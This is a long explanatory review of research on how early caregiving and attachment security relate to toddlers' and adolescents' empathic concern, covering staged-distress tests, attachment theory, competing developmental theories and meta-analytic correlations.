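# Early caregiving, attachment and the development of empathic concern

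## What empathic concern is and what the question asks

Empathic concern, which psychologists also call sympathy, is feeling for someone in distress or need and caring about their welfare. It moves people to help, and children show it before they can say much about it. Many psychologists believe that children come to feel it because someone first cared for them. Researchers have tested this belief in studies of ordinary families, twins, children from orphanages and laboratory animals. They have not always meant the same thing by "empathy", so the terms need defining first.

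### What a toddler may do when someone is hurt

In one widely used test, a toddler plays on the floor while her mother, following a researcher's script, pretends to catch a finger in a clipboard. The mother cries out, rubs the finger and grimaces for thirty seconds, then acts as if the pain is fading for thirty more. She avoids eye contact with the child to avoid inviting a response.

When a mother is hurt, her child may start to fret, with no sign of knowing where the upset came from. This is emotional contagion, and even newborns cry when they hear another baby cry. Or the child may see that her mother is hurt but find it too much, and turn away or cry for comfort herself. Psychologists call this personal distress, which is discomfort at another's suffering that moves a person to relieve their own feelings, whether by helping or by leaving the room. If instead the child stops playing, her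 face falls and she leans towards her mother, she is showing empathic concern.

She may also look from the finger to the clipboard and ask "Owie?", which is an early form of cognitive empathy, or understanding what another person feels. Affective empathy means sharing that feeling or responding to it emotionally. She may pat her mother, fetch a bandage or hit the clipboard. These all count as prosocial behaviour, which means acts that benefit others, whatever the motive.

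These responses often occur together, but any of them can occur without the rest. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of how children come to help others, separates knowing how another person feels from caring about it. A bully who knows exactly what will hurt understands the victim's feelings but doesn't care about them. Children also help others for praise or because an adult expects it. Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Caring babies* that concern and personal distress start from the same arousal, and that which one results depends on whether the child can regulate that arousal well enough to keep her attention on the other person.

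### How researchers measure concern

Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (2008), in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, used the clipboard script and three others like it with 409 pairs of twins in Colorado, at 14, 20, 24 and 36 months. In one of the others, an examiner shut her finger in a suitcase. Observers scored the videotapes for empathic concern, giving a 1 for none, a 2 for a fleeting furrow of the brow, a 3 for a face that stayed sober and a 4 for sustained sadness, with cooing or a look of sympathy. They rated the child's attempts to work out what had happened on a separate scale.

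One such episode is a weak guide to the next. Concern for the mother at home correlated at only about .24 with concern for the mother in the laboratory, where 1 would mean that the two visits ranked the children identically and 0 that they were unrelated. Concern at 14 months did not significantly predict concern at 36 months. Much of this inconsistency is probably noise from very short observations. When Knafo and colleagues combined concern and inquiry, towards both adults, into one statistical factor, scores at 14 months accounted for 58% of the variation in scores at 20 months. Still, when a study relates a mother's care to a minute of her toddler's facial expressions, a small correlation may result more from the imprecise measure than from a weak link between care and concern.

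For older children, researchers often use questionnaires in which a parent rates how the child usually reacts when others are upset. These cover many more occasions than a staged injury does, but the parent who fills in the form is often the person whose caregiving is under study. Adolescents and adults can rate themselves, though a wish to look kind can bias their answers. *Empathy and Parental Sensitivity in Child Attachment and Socioemotional Development* (Santana-Ferrándiz, Ibáñez-Pérez and Moret-Tatay, 2025) summarises a common framework for self-rating, developed by the psychologist Mark Davis, as four dimensions: perspective-taking, empathic concern, personal distress and fantasy (imagining oneself into fictional situations).

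Other tasks have something at stake. In the experiments in *The influence of empathic concern on prosocial behavior in children*, researchers aroused children's empathy for another individual and then let them divide resources. Five- and six-year-olds were more generous towards someone they had been led to feel for. Such tasks measure giving, from which researchers must infer concern.

Callous-unemotional traits are low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others in a child. Clinicians adopted the idea to identify a particular group of children with serious conduct problems, and they usually measure these traits by questionnaire. In the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, for example, parents, teachers or young people rate statements about remorse, indifference to other people's feelings, shallow emotion and whether the child cares about schoolwork. A high score therefore reflects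 much more than low empathic concern. The questionnaire also doesn't involve observing how the child responds to someone who is hurt or pretending to be. A shy toddler who hangs back when a stranger bumps a knee may score low on concern without being callous.

### When concern appears

According to the psychologist Martin Hoffman's classic timetable, infants in their first year become distressed when others are but cannot feel concern, because they do not yet distinguish another person's distress from their own. Concern appears around the middle of the second year, when children begin to recognise themselves in a mirror. Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, in *Concern for Others in the First Year of Life*, rejected this timetable, arguing that concern requires only an implicit sense of being separate from others. This sense seems to be present very early, since newborns respond differently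 to a recording of their own cry than to one of another baby's.

To test the idea, Davidov and colleagues followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months. On a scale from 0 to 3, three-month-olds averaged 0.64 for concern when someone was in distress and 0.25 in neutral episodes, when a mother read aloud or a baby on video babbled. At six months the figures were 1.02 and 0.27. The infants' own distress was no higher in the distress episodes than in the neutral ones, which is some evidence against Hoffman's account. No infant helped or comforted at 3 or 6 months, but 14% did at 12 months and 41% at 18.

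Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, objected that a furrowed brow might be surprise, and that a mother reading aloud is a poor comparison because nothing surprising happens. They used the same scale with 127 infants but added an experimenter who burst out laughing for a minute. At six months, the infants scored 0.32 for the crying experimenter and 0.15 for the laughing one. The difference was real but tiny, and infants who scored higher on concern also tended to be more distressed themselves. By 18 months the gap had widened, with scores that work out at roughly 1.2 for crying and under 0.1 for laughing. This was also the first age at which children who showed more concern for their mothers showed more for the experimenter.

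The laughing adult is the better control, and it makes the first-year evidence look weaker. At six months, the Israeli infants averaged 1.13 for the experimenter's pretend injury, more than three times the score that Paulus and colleagues recorded on what was meant to be the same scale, so the coders may not have been counting the same facial expressions. Hoffman's mechanism also received little support, because mirror self-recognition at 18 months was only weakly linked to concern for the mother and not linked to concern for the experimenter.

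In *Early empathy development*, a third team (Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader sample of infants, from rural Uganda and from in and around York, England. In the control condition, an adult had the same accident but showed no pain. At nine months, 37% of the Ugandan infants and 25% of the British infants looked concerned when their mother seemed hurt, compared with 5% or fewer in the control condition. At the same age, 16% and 9%, respectively, tried to comfort her. The control adult was emotionally flat, though, so the objection about arousal still applies. *Empathy development from birth to three* (Davidov, Roth-Hanania and colleagues, 2025) still describes the onset of other-oriented empathy as debated.

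Researchers disagree less about the timing of later development. Children comfort others much more often during their second year. Speidel, Orlitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, write that children can understand and talk about views that differ from their own from about age four. Children keep getting better at recognizing complex emotions from age 6 to 16, and in one study of 14- to 17-year-olds, empathic concern held steady.

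The dispute over whether infants show concern in their first year matters for how large a role care could play. A child who first shows concern at 18 months has had a year and a half of being fed, held and soothed in which to learn it. If concern is already present at three months, care has had much less time to influence it, though some influence is still possible.

### Attachment and sensitive care

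Most research on care and concern borrows its ideas and instruments from attachment theory. John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist who worked with troubled children and studied the effects of separating them from their mothers, proposed that human infants have evolved to form a tie to a particular caregiver and to seek that person out when frightened or hurt. The tie helps protect the infant, and feeding alone does not explain it. The caregiver need not be the mother.

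Mary Ainsworth, an American-Canadian psychologist who had worked with Bowlby in London, devised the Strange Situation, a procedure for observing the tie in about twenty minutes. *From security to attachment* (van Rosmalen, 2015) traces its history and describes its eight short episodes. Caregiver and child, usually about a year old, enter an unfamiliar playroom, and a stranger joins them. The caregiver then leaves the child with the stranger. In the fifth episode, the caregiver comes back and the stranger goes. The caregiver then leaves again, and the child is alone. The stranger returns first, followed by the caregiver.

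Coders look mainly at how the child behaves during the two reunions, and give less weight to whether she cries at the separation. They note whether she seeks contact, avoids it or resists it, and how soon she goes back to playing. They then sort children into four patterns. *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), a meta-analysis of more than 285 studies, gives the worldwide share of children in each pattern.

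| Pattern | Behaviour at reunion | Care that theorists think lies behind it | Share of 20,720 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Seeks contact or greets the caregiver, settles, returns to play | Reliable, sensitive answers to signals | 51.6% |
| Avoidant | Ignores or turns away from the caregiver, shows little upset | Rejection, or consistently low sensitivity | 14.7% |
| Resistant (ambivalent) | Wants contact but fights it, cannot settle | Inconsistent sensitivity | 10.2% |
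| Disorganised | Freezes, contradicts itself, or seems afraid of the caregiver | A caregiver who is a source of fear as well as comfort | 23.5% |

Attachment security is a child's confidence, shown in behaviour, that a particular caregiver will be available and will comfort them. Ainsworth (1979), in *Infant—Mother Attachment*, traced it to the mother's sensitivity. In the Baltimore homes she had observed, the mothers of secure babies responded more sensitively throughout the first year. She defined sensitivity as noticing a child's signals, reading them correctly and responding promptly and appropriately. She thought a baby treated this way builds a "working model" of the mother as someone who can be reached and will respond.

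Two cautions apply to all research that relies on these measures. First, van Rosmalen notes that forty years of research have given only mixed support to the strong claims that sensitivity is the main source of security and that security has a lasting influence on later development. Second, sensitivity scores depend on the situation researchers observe. Paulus and colleagues, for instance, filmed mothers and babies playing with toys for eight minutes. A session like that may show little of a parent's responsiveness to distress, the part of sensitivity that concerns crying, fear and pain, and a parent can be warm and lively at play yet poor at comforting. If children learn concern from being comforted, a play session could miss the most relevant part of sensitivity.

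### Three claims and what would count against them

"We care because we were cared for" can mean more than one thing, and there is a rival idea that leaves care out altogether.

The rival view, the needs claim, is that having needs and being vulnerable is enough to ground concern for others who are vulnerable, because a creature that can go hungry or be hurt knows from its own experience what is at stake for another. Some artificial intelligence researchers rely on this claim when they propose giving artificial agents needs of their own, such as an energy level that must not run down, in the hope that concern for others will follow.

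A being with ordinary needs and vulnerability that never came to feel concern would count against the claim that needs are enough for concern to develop. Children with marked callous-unemotional traits seem to be examples, since they too get hungry and hurt. A defender can fairly reply that needs are enough only in a child who develops normally. But normal development includes years of care, so with that condition the claim no longer rests on needs alone.

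The strong care claim is that children do not develop concern for others unless someone has cared for them. A child who grew up with almost no responsive care and still showed ordinary concern would be strong evidence against this. Any such child must have received some care, because an infant whom nobody feeds or keeps warm dies. The Strange Situation is of little use for testing the claim, because an avoidant or resistant child has had a caregiver, often a devoted one, and has formed an attachment. Ainsworth held that infants fail to attach only when they have too little interaction with any one person, and she added that nobody had established how much they need.

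The weak care claim is that better care causes children to feel more concern or changes whom they feel it for. A correlation between sensitive parenting and kind children is not enough to show this, because sensitive parents may have kind children through the genes they pass on, or because an easy, sociable baby is easier to respond to well. The claim would be doubtful if trials that improved parents' care left their children's concern unchanged, or if the link between care and concern disappeared once researchers accounted for heredity.

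The strong care claim and the needs claim cannot both be true, since a neglected child has needs like any other child. The weak claim is compatible with either. For example, having needs might give a child the capacity for concern, while care determines how much concern the child shows and to whom.

That possibility depends on separating the question of why humans are capable of concern at all from the question of why some show more of it than others. Among well-fed children, differences in diet explain little of the difference in height, though every child needs food to grow. Similarly, if nearly every child in a sample has had good enough care, care may explain little of the variation in concern and still be necessary for all of them to develop it. Conversely, a finding that sensitive parenting adds to a child's concern would not show that neglected children have none. An evolutionary account,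 such as the proposal that concern began with parents' responses to their own young, addresses why the species has the capacity but not what each child needs in order to develop it.

Most studies of care and concern compare children within the ordinary range. The Colorado twins, for example, had parents who were slightly older and somewhat better educated than most parents of newborns in the state. A sample like that can help explain why one two-year-old looks upset when someone else pinches a finger and another goes on playing, but it probably doesn't include any child who was never comforted.

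## Theories of how being cared for could produce concern for others

Psychologists have proposed several ways in which being fed, warmed and comforted thousands of times could lead a toddler to care when her mother pretends to hurt a finger. She may have learned to expect comfort and to calm down, which leaves her free to attend to someone else. She may be copying what her parents do and say. Or she may have learned to recognise feelings in her own body because someone kept responding to them. Other theorists think received care matters much less, and trace concern to the urge to look after offspring or to abilities that infants have almost from birth.

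### Attachment theory

Bowlby distinguished two sets of motives, which he called behavioural systems. The attachment system makes a frightened child seek protection from a caregiver. The caregiving system makes a person respond to someone else's need. When a father picks up his crying baby, both want the baby to be safe, but only the father wants this for someone else. *A Lifespan Perspective on Attachment and Care for Others* (Shaver, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea of a caregiving system to anyone who responds to a person in distress, even a stranger, and traces how a child's attachment could affect that system.

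These theories start with how a baby is comforted. When she cries, the same few people usually come and soothe her. Over many such episodes, she builds what Bowlby called an internal working model of her mother, herself and other people in general. If her caregivers are sensitive, she comes to expect people to respond to distress, and to see herself as worth helping and able to get help.

The psychologist Susan Johnson and her colleagues found signs of these expectations in infants. They showed the infants a large oval, the "caregiver", and a small oval, the "child", which seemed distressed when the two separated. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Secure infants looked longer when the large oval ignored the small one, and insecure infants looked longer when it responded. Babies seem to form expectations about comfort that fit their own experience, but a baby could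 expect the large oval to help the small one without wanting to help anyone.

Being soothed also gives the baby practice in calming down, and over time she can do more of it alone. *School-Aged Children With Higher Reflective Functioning Exhibit Lower Cardiovascular Reactivity* describes how a child whose caregiver rejects her distress or responds to it unpredictably may learn to shut her feelings down or to amplify them.

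When another child cries, a toddler who has learned to calm herself is less likely to slip into personal distress, so she can keep her attention on the other child. If she has also learned to think well of other people, she will find it easier to see them as deserving sympathy. An insecure child may be too worried about her own safety to do either.

This account is weakest at explaining where the concern itself comes from. A calm child can watch another cry and feel nothing. Good control of emotion may even help some people stay emotionally distant from others. *Attachment and the Development of Moral Emotions in Children and Adolescents* (Martins, Santos and colleagues, 2021) reports that empathic sensitivity was lowest in teenagers who were anxious about attachment and also good at regulating their emotions.

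The working model doesn't by itself explain how "others care for me" becomes "I care for others", and Shaver and colleagues concede that this is unclear. They cite the psychologists Alan Sroufe and June Fleeson's suggestion that a child who receives good care learns both roles in the relationship and can take the comforter's role when someone else is hurt. She might also learn the routines of comforting the way she learns to eat with a spoon.

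Bowlby himself held that people have an innate caregiving system. If so, being cared for adjusts an existing system and doesn't have to create concern. Fear for oneself can interfere with that system. This is the weak care claim. To reach the strong claim, an attachment theorist would have to add that the caregiving system fails to develop in a child nobody cares for.

Security might also contribute less to concern than the theory suggests. Shaver and colleagues allow that sensitive parenting could produce both security and concern, in which case the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents* adds that empathy may contribute to security, since an empathic child finds it easier to form close, secure friendships.

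### Bowlby's affectionless children

Early in his career, Bowlby came closer to the strong claim. In *The heart's affections*, a 1953 magazine article, he recalled treating a boy who stole and seemed not to care about anything. He blamed a long hospital stay that had separated the boy from his mother very early in life. More such children came to his London clinic, and neither punishment nor kindness seemed to affect them. He called them "affectionless characters".

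In 1944 Bowlby published case histories of 88 children from the clinic, half of whom had come because they stole. He judged 14 of the thieves to be affectionless. In *Forty-four juvenile thieves revisited*, Follan and Minnis (2010) went back to his cases and found early, prolonged separations from the main caregiver in 12 of the 14 affectionless children and in only 7 of the other 74.

One of the 14 was Betty, whom her school referred at age five for stealing pennies. When Betty was seven months old, her mother discovered that her husband was already married. Betty then went through a series of foster homes and spent a year in a convent school. Back at home, her mother said, she looked like a child who had "just come in to play" and didn't seem to belong. When teachers punished her she "became wooden", but the clinic staff found her delightful.

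The difference between the groups is large, but it is weak evidence. Bowlby started with troubled children and looked back at their histories, so he could not know how many separated children had turned out well. Even in his clinic, 7 of the 19 children with long early separations were not affectionless. Follan and Minnis suspect that maltreatment did more damage than separation. Betty's carers had reportedly treated her harshly, and all 12 of the separated affectionless children had gone through several moves or other hardships, such as a hospital stay without visits from their parents. Bowlby also described a general coldness and did not test how the children responded to someone in pain.

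His explanation of that coldness further complicates the strong claim, because he thought these children were protecting themselves. *Bowlby's contribution for an ASBO age*, from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, quotes him describing their attitude as "do not let us care too much for anyone." A child who refuses to care because she has lost someone was once able to care. She may also have had months or years of good care before the loss, which makes her a poor example of a child who never received any.

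In his 1951 report for the World Health Organization, *Maternal Care and Mental Health*, Bowlby nevertheless concluded that a long lack of maternal care in early childhood could gravely affect a person's character for life. A review of the report lists "no capacity to care for people" among the typical features of children who grew up in institutions or had a bad relationship with their mother.

### Learning from example and from talk

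Parents also teach concern, whether or not they mean to. A girl sees her father pick up her crying brother and rub his back. She tries it herself, and her father is pleased. When she pushes a friend over, her mother points out that he is crying because the fall hurt him. Psychologists call this kind of explanation "induction". The girl learns to recognise a feeling and its cause, and she learns what people do about it. Eventually she can respond without an adult prompting her.

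Ainsworth and her colleagues doubted that children needed this much instruction. They thought that infants are ready from birth to respond to other people's signals, and do so willingly if their mother responds to theirs. Shaver and colleagues extend the idea to empathy, suggesting that it could develop within a responsive relationship without explicit teaching.

The two views differ over whether a child has to receive care herself. If she learns by example, she could learn a lot from watching her parents look after a sick grandmother. In 1979 the psychologist Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues argued that children must also experience their parents' empathy themselves. Both kinds of learning may work together. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska found that positive parenting was linked to a stronger conscience only in securely attached children, perhaps because a child who trusts her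 parents is more willing to accept what they teach.

The way adults respond to a child's distress may also teach her whose distress to take seriously. Three-year-olds show more concern for an adult whose distress fits the harm done to him than for one whose distress does not. Shaver and colleagues suspect that children learn such rules from how people have responded to them when they were upset. If so, care would influence when and for whom children feel concern, as well as how much.

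*Empathy across development* offers some evidence that parents pass on their way of interpreting distress. In 88 pairs of mothers and four-year-olds, mothers who explained a child's distress by the situation or the child's feelings, and judged it less negatively, felt more empathy for the child. Their children responded with more empathy to an experimenter's distress two weeks later. But mothers and children also share genes, which could account for some or all of the resemblance.

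Gratitude is a more direct route from receiving help to giving it. Speidel and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds seemed more motivated to help someone who had helped them than someone who had not, judging by their pupils, which widen with arousal. In another, four-year-olds who had been helped were more likely to share with a different child, but three-year-olds were not. Helping only those who have helped you is closer to reciprocity than to concern, so the four-year-olds' sharing is better evidence of concern, although sharing can have many motives.

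### Learning to read one's own body

In 1935, the psychiatrist Ian Suttie asked whether a baby's tie to her mother rests only on the bodily needs the mother meets, or whether the baby needs company for its own sake. van der Horst (2009), in *John Bowlby and ethology*, describes how Suttie and other British psychiatrists came to see security and company as basic needs, a view that Bowlby took up. Some recent theorists have returned to hunger and warmth, but they give the caregiver a larger role than supplying milk.

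These theories start from how little a newborn can do for herself. She cannot find food, and she has trouble keeping her temperature steady or calming down when upset. According to *Humming and Homeostasis*, many of the systems that keep an infant's body in balance already work at birth but become stable only with a caregiver's help, which psychologists call co-regulation.

In *Mentalizing homeostasis*, Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017) argue that infants learn what they feel through co-regulation. They assume that the brain constantly tries to predict the signals it receives, including those it senses from inside the body (interoception). A hungry baby has an unpleasant sensation that she cannot yet interpret. She cries, someone feeds her and the sensation stops. After many repetitions, her brain can predict which remedy stops which sensation, and the vague discomfort becomes something more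 like hunger.

The baby is also pressed against another warm, moving body for much of this time. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris think that she learns to distinguish herself from other people partly by sorting out which signals come from which body. Much later, a clearer awareness of her own bodily feelings helps her understand and empathise with others. They give the example of a child who scrapes her knee and looks at her parent before deciding how upset to be. They suggest that she has learned about even her own pain partly from other people.

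They think humans evolved the capacity to feel and that care determines the particular quality of what each infant feels. They don't claim that an infant without a caregiver would feel nothing, and they point out that an infant with no caregiver at all would die.

*Social regulation of allostasis* (Atzil and Barrett, 2017), a commentary on that article, likewise stresses that caregivers keep infants alive and help them learn concepts. Allostasis is the body's process of anticipating its needs and preparing to meet them. According to a 2026 interview in Early Childhood Matters, a baby learns that her life depends on another person as the caregiver supplies food, warmth and sleep, and this is how people learn to love.

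This may explain why a baby loves her mother, but not why she would feel concern for a stranger who has never fed her. She may even value her mother mainly as a source of relief. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's theory has a similar problem. A child who can read her own feelings may be better at reading other people's, but she won't necessarily care about them, since bullies can read feelings too. Their theory therefore explains cognitive empathy better than concern. Zahavi and Rochat (2017), in *Embodied mentalization and selfhood*, also question whether Fotopoulou and Tsakiris give enough attention to how self-awareness and relations with others develop together.

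Co-regulation combines needs and care in a single explanation. Like the needs claim, it begins with a creature that can go hungry or cold. But a baby learns about other people from hunger only because she can't end it herself. A creature with the same needs that could feed itself from birth would not learn about others this way.

### Concern as an extension of parental care

Evolutionary theorists start with the caregiver. A parent who responds to hungry or frightened young will raise more of them, and the young inherit the tendency to respond. Mother rats, for example, carry stray pups back to the nest. The psychologist Stephanie Preston argues that humans inherited brain mechanisms similar to those behind this behavior, and that these make people want to help anyone who, like a stray pup, is helpless, distressed and in immediate need.

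The primatologist Frans de Waal traced empathy to parental care and thought that its oldest component was being affected by another's emotional state. The philosopher Patricia Churchland proposes that evolution extended the brain circuits animals use to look after themselves, so that a threat to their offspring troubles them much as a threat to themselves would. She argues that in some species this concern later spread to mates, relatives and friends.

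The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that human mothers have long relied on other group members, whom biologists call allomothers, to help raise children. A baby with several possible carers had to win their attention, so babies who were good at reading and engaging other people were more likely to survive. On this view, the need for care shaped human social abilities over many generations.

These theories count against the claim that having needs of one's own is enough to produce concern for others. A sea turtle can go hungry and be hurt, but it doesn't care for its young; it buries its eggs on a beach and leaves. If Preston, de Waal and Churchland are right, concern evolved in animals whose young needed care.

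Evolutionary accounts of caregiving do not clearly conflict with the claim that being cared for produces concern for others. The mechanisms for giving care might still need care in order to develop, and researchers have tested this possibility by rearing animals without their mothers. Bowlby accepted that humans have an evolved caregiving system and thought that experience shaped it. The main disagreement is over how much this system can develop in a child to whom few people have responded.

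### Concern that needs little teaching

Nativists hold that concern grows out of abilities that infants have from birth or soon after. Hoffman shares this view with Davidov and colleagues, but they disagree about when concern appears. Hoffman thought that part of a newborn's distress at another baby's cry later turns into concern. He thought parents also played a part in this, for example through the explanations they give when a child has hurt someone.

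Davidov and colleagues rely on an early sense of self that conflicts with Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's account. If a newborn can already tell her own cry from another baby's, she did not need months of feeding and holding to develop a first sense of self. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris could reply that this sense is only a beginning and that care builds a fuller one.

The need to regulate arousal also poses a problem for nativist theories. Davidov and colleagues consider this regulation necessary for concern, but a three-month-old can do little of it herself, and someone usually holds or soothes her. Concern that appears with almost no teaching could therefore still depend on care.

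### What each theory predicts

The theories have different implications for children who lack care, for identical twins whose parents treat them differently and for children whose care improves. Few theorists have spelled these out, so the predictions below are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Theory | Children deprived of care | Identical twins treated differently | Children whose care improves |
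|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Less concern, or concern that they suppress; more personal distress | The twin who receives more comfort shows more concern | Concern increases as the child becomes more secure |
| Example and talk | Little concern, unless they see people caring for others | Little difference if both twins watch and listen to the same parents | Concern increases as new carers demonstrate and explain it, even in older children |
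| Bodily co-regulation | Trouble reading their own feelings, and so other people's | The twin whom adults soothe more reliably reads feelings better | Some gain, probably smaller the later the change comes |
| Evolved caregiving | Concern still appears, unless the mechanism needs care to develop | Little difference | Little change, unless fear was holding concern back |
| Nativist | Concern still appears, though distress may hide it | Little difference | Little change, apart from what better regulation allows |

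## Attachment security and empathy in correlational studies

Attachment theorists expect securely attached children to show more concern than insecure ones when someone else is upset. Psychologists have tested this by watching young children and, far more often, by giving questionnaires to teenagers. On average, more secure participants score a little higher on empathy. The link is weaker for sharing others' feelings than for understanding them, and several things besides good early care could explain the link.

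### Watching children respond to distress

In 1989, Roberta Kestenbaum, Ellen Farber and Alan Sroufe published observations of how preschoolers responded to another child's real, unstaged distress in a familiar place. Children with a history of secure attachment responded with more empathy than avoidant children. De Sanctis and Mesurado (2022) report in *Attachment Style and Empathy in Late children, Adolescents, and Adults* that resistant attachment, which researchers usually call anxious attachment in older children and adults, had no clear link with empathy.

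A Dutch team staged the distress instead, which let them compare a child's response to her mother with her response to a stranger. *Development of Empathy in Girls during the Second Year of Life* (van der Mark, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2002) reports on 125 first-born girls at 16 and 22 months. *Morality from infancy to middle childhood* (Pannebakker, 2007) describes the procedure and follows the same girls to age seven, but gives the earlier ages as 18 and 24 months.

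An experimenter visited each girl at home and pretended for about 30 seconds that she had hurt her own finger. Five minutes later the mother pretended to hurt her knee, and after another pause she coughed as if she were choking. About a week later, both women pretended to hurt themselves again in the laboratory. Observers rated each response from 1, for no interest, to 7, for clear concern and a clear attempt to help. They kept each girl's highest score for each adult.

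Between the two ages, the girls' average concern score rose from 5.00 to 5.48 for the mother but fell from 4.92 to 3.76 for the experimenter. The fall is odd, because children get better at understanding other people as they grow. Pannebakker suggests that fear may be part of the reason, since other researchers had found that more fearful two-year-olds show less concern for strangers. A wary toddler may stay close to her mother and so score lower, because the highest scores went to girls who approached the victim or helped. In a study of twins, however, concern for an unfamiliar adult increased between 14 and 36 months.

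Less securely attached girls showed less concern for the experimenter, and so did more fearful girls. This fits attachment theory, but security may have made the girls bolder with strangers without making them care more. The result also may not apply to people the girls knew well, because their concern for their mothers was almost unrelated to their concern for the experimenter, with correlations of .12 to .16 at the three ages.

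Other researchers had found that children who were securely attached at age two were more helpful at five. Pannebakker points out that those children may have had good parents at both ages, so the care they were receiving at five could explain the result. She therefore measured girls' attachment and their mothers' sensitivity both in infancy and at age seven, and asked teachers to rate the girls' prosocial behaviour.

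In the 72 girls with complete data, early security predicted teachers' ratings of prosocial behaviour even after controlling for the mother's sensitivity at both ages, the girl's current security, the number of siblings and social class. A difference of one standard deviation in early security was associated with a difference of a little under a third of a standard deviation in prosocial behaviour. The girl's current security and the mother's current sensitivity did not predict the ratings.

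This is some of the better evidence for a lasting link, because the teachers had no part in judging attachment. However, almost half of the original 131 girls were missing by then. The teachers' questionnaire also covered whether the girl made friends easily and whether other children liked her, so a popular child could score well without being especially concerned about anyone.

In *Empathy in Parents and Children*, Stern (2016) tested a larger part of the theory, that empathic parents raise empathic children by making them feel secure, with 89 preschoolers and their mothers. If this is right, security should account for at least part of the resemblance between parent and child. Secure children were more empathic, and children of more empathic mothers were also more empathic on some measures. But security did not explain the link between the mothers' empathy and the children's.

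### What the pooled studies found

Individual studies of this kind are small and their results often conflict, so three teams have carried out meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents*, by a Chinese team, pools 50 studies from 12 countries. *Linking attachment to empathy in childhood and adolescence* (2021) also covers 50 studies, many of them probably the same. The third, by De Sanctis and Mesurado, leaves out young children and includes adults.

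| Meta-analysis | People | Ages | Secure | Avoidant | Anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents* | 24,572 | 2 to 20 | .26 | −.10 | .03, not significant |
| *Linking attachment to empathy in childhood and adolescence* | 29,653 | 0 to 18 | .27 | Negative | No link |
| de Sanctis and Mesurado | 11,542 for security, about 3,000 for the other patterns | 9 to 47 | .22 | −.22 | −.11, not significant |

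A correlation of .26 means that differences in security account for about 7% of the variation in empathy, since .26 squared is about .07. "Account for" is a statistical term here and does not mean that security causes that 7%.

Attachment security is a poor guide to whether a particular child is empathic. If children were split into more and less secure halves, and also into more and less empathic halves, a correlation of .26 between the two splits would mean that 63 of every 100 children in the more secure half were also in the more empathic half, compared with 37 of every 100 in the less secure half. Most of these studies used graded scores, for which the same correlation implies a smaller gap, roughly 58 to 42.

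Even this figure is higher than the correlations researchers observed. Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are, so the Chinese team adjusted each result upwards to estimate the correlation that better measures would have produced.

Security correlated more strongly with cognitive empathy (.26) than with affective empathy (.16, or less than 3% of the variation). The affective figure is more relevant here because empathic concern is a feeling.

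Still, .16 may underestimate the link between security and concern. Many scales of affective empathy measure personal distress as well as concern. If security increases concern and reduces personal distress, as attachment theorists believe, combining the two will hide part of the link. The meta-analysis gives no separate figure for concern. Martins and colleagues searched 30 years of research on attachment and moral emotions and classed none of the studies they found as being about sympathy.

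The results for avoidant attachment are more surprising, given the theory that avoidant children learn to shut down their feelings. A correlation of −.10 means avoidance accounts for only 1% of the variation in empathy, and −.22 means about 5%. Children whose caregivers often turned them away seem, on average, to be nearly as empathic as other children. This counts against any version of the theory in which rejection destroys concern, though the measures are too crude to rule out a larger effect in some children.

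An average correlation near zero between anxious attachment and empathy may hide opposite tendencies. De Sanctis and Mesurado suggest that some anxious people are attentive to others because they want to be accepted, while others find another person's suffering overwhelming and withdraw from it. A questionnaire that counts personal distress as empathy would make these groups even harder to tell apart, because it would give overwhelmed people high scores too.

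### Missing studies and shared informants

Journals are more likely to accept a study that finds a link than one that does not, and researchers may never write up a disappointing result. This publication bias makes the average correlation in published studies too high. In *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents*, the correlation between security and empathy was .28 in published studies and .15 in unpublished ones.

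The Chinese team also ran a standard test for publication bias, which checks whether small studies with weak results seem to be missing, and found no serious problem. But the direct comparison is harder to dismiss because it uses unpublished results. Only six samples were unpublished, and they may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their measures. It is still safer to treat .26 as nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

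Another problem is that, in most of these studies, the same teenager fills in one questionnaire about her relationships and another about her own empathy. If she likes to think of herself as both loved and kind, she will give high ratings on both. A bad mood could lower both. The two scores would then be correlated even if security had nothing to do with how she treats people. This shared-informant bias affects every study in de Sanctis and Mesurado's analysis, because they chose only studies in which people rated themselves.

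Shared-informant bias probably doesn't explain the whole link between attachment security and empathy, because the link also appears in studies that tested empathy with a task instead of a questionnaire. Across nine such samples the correlation was .22, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from .12 to .31. The Chinese team did not adjust for measurement error in these tasks. A child's response to one staged injury only weakly predicts her response to the next, so .22 may be an underestimate.

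The correlation depended more on which questionnaire a study used than on whether it used a questionnaire or a task. The average correlation was .19 in studies that used Davis's four-part self-rating scale, which includes personal distress and fantasy, and .37 in those that used the Basic Empathy Scale. It was also stronger in Eastern countries (.31) than in Western ones (.21). The researchers suggest that people in Eastern cultures pay more attention to other people's needs, but they could not test this.

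One very large survey can also dominate an average. A single study of Chinese adolescents supplied 6,301 of the 11,542 people in de Sanctis and Mesurado's average for security. It seems to have had little effect on the result, which was .23 when large studies counted for much more and .22 when studies were weighted more equally.

### Teenagers' attachment and early care

Participants in the Chinese team's analysis were 14 years old on average. Researchers usually measure attachment at that age by asking teenagers how much they trust their parents, how well they communicate with them and whether they feel alienated from them. Some questionnaires include the same questions about friends. The answers describe the teenagers' current relationships as they see them, and may reveal little about whether anyone comforted them as babies.

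Only 56% of the Dutch girls had the same attachment pattern at age seven as at 18 months, not much more than chance would produce. If security can change this much in about six years, a questionnaire at age 14 is a poor substitute for a Strange Situation assessment at age one.

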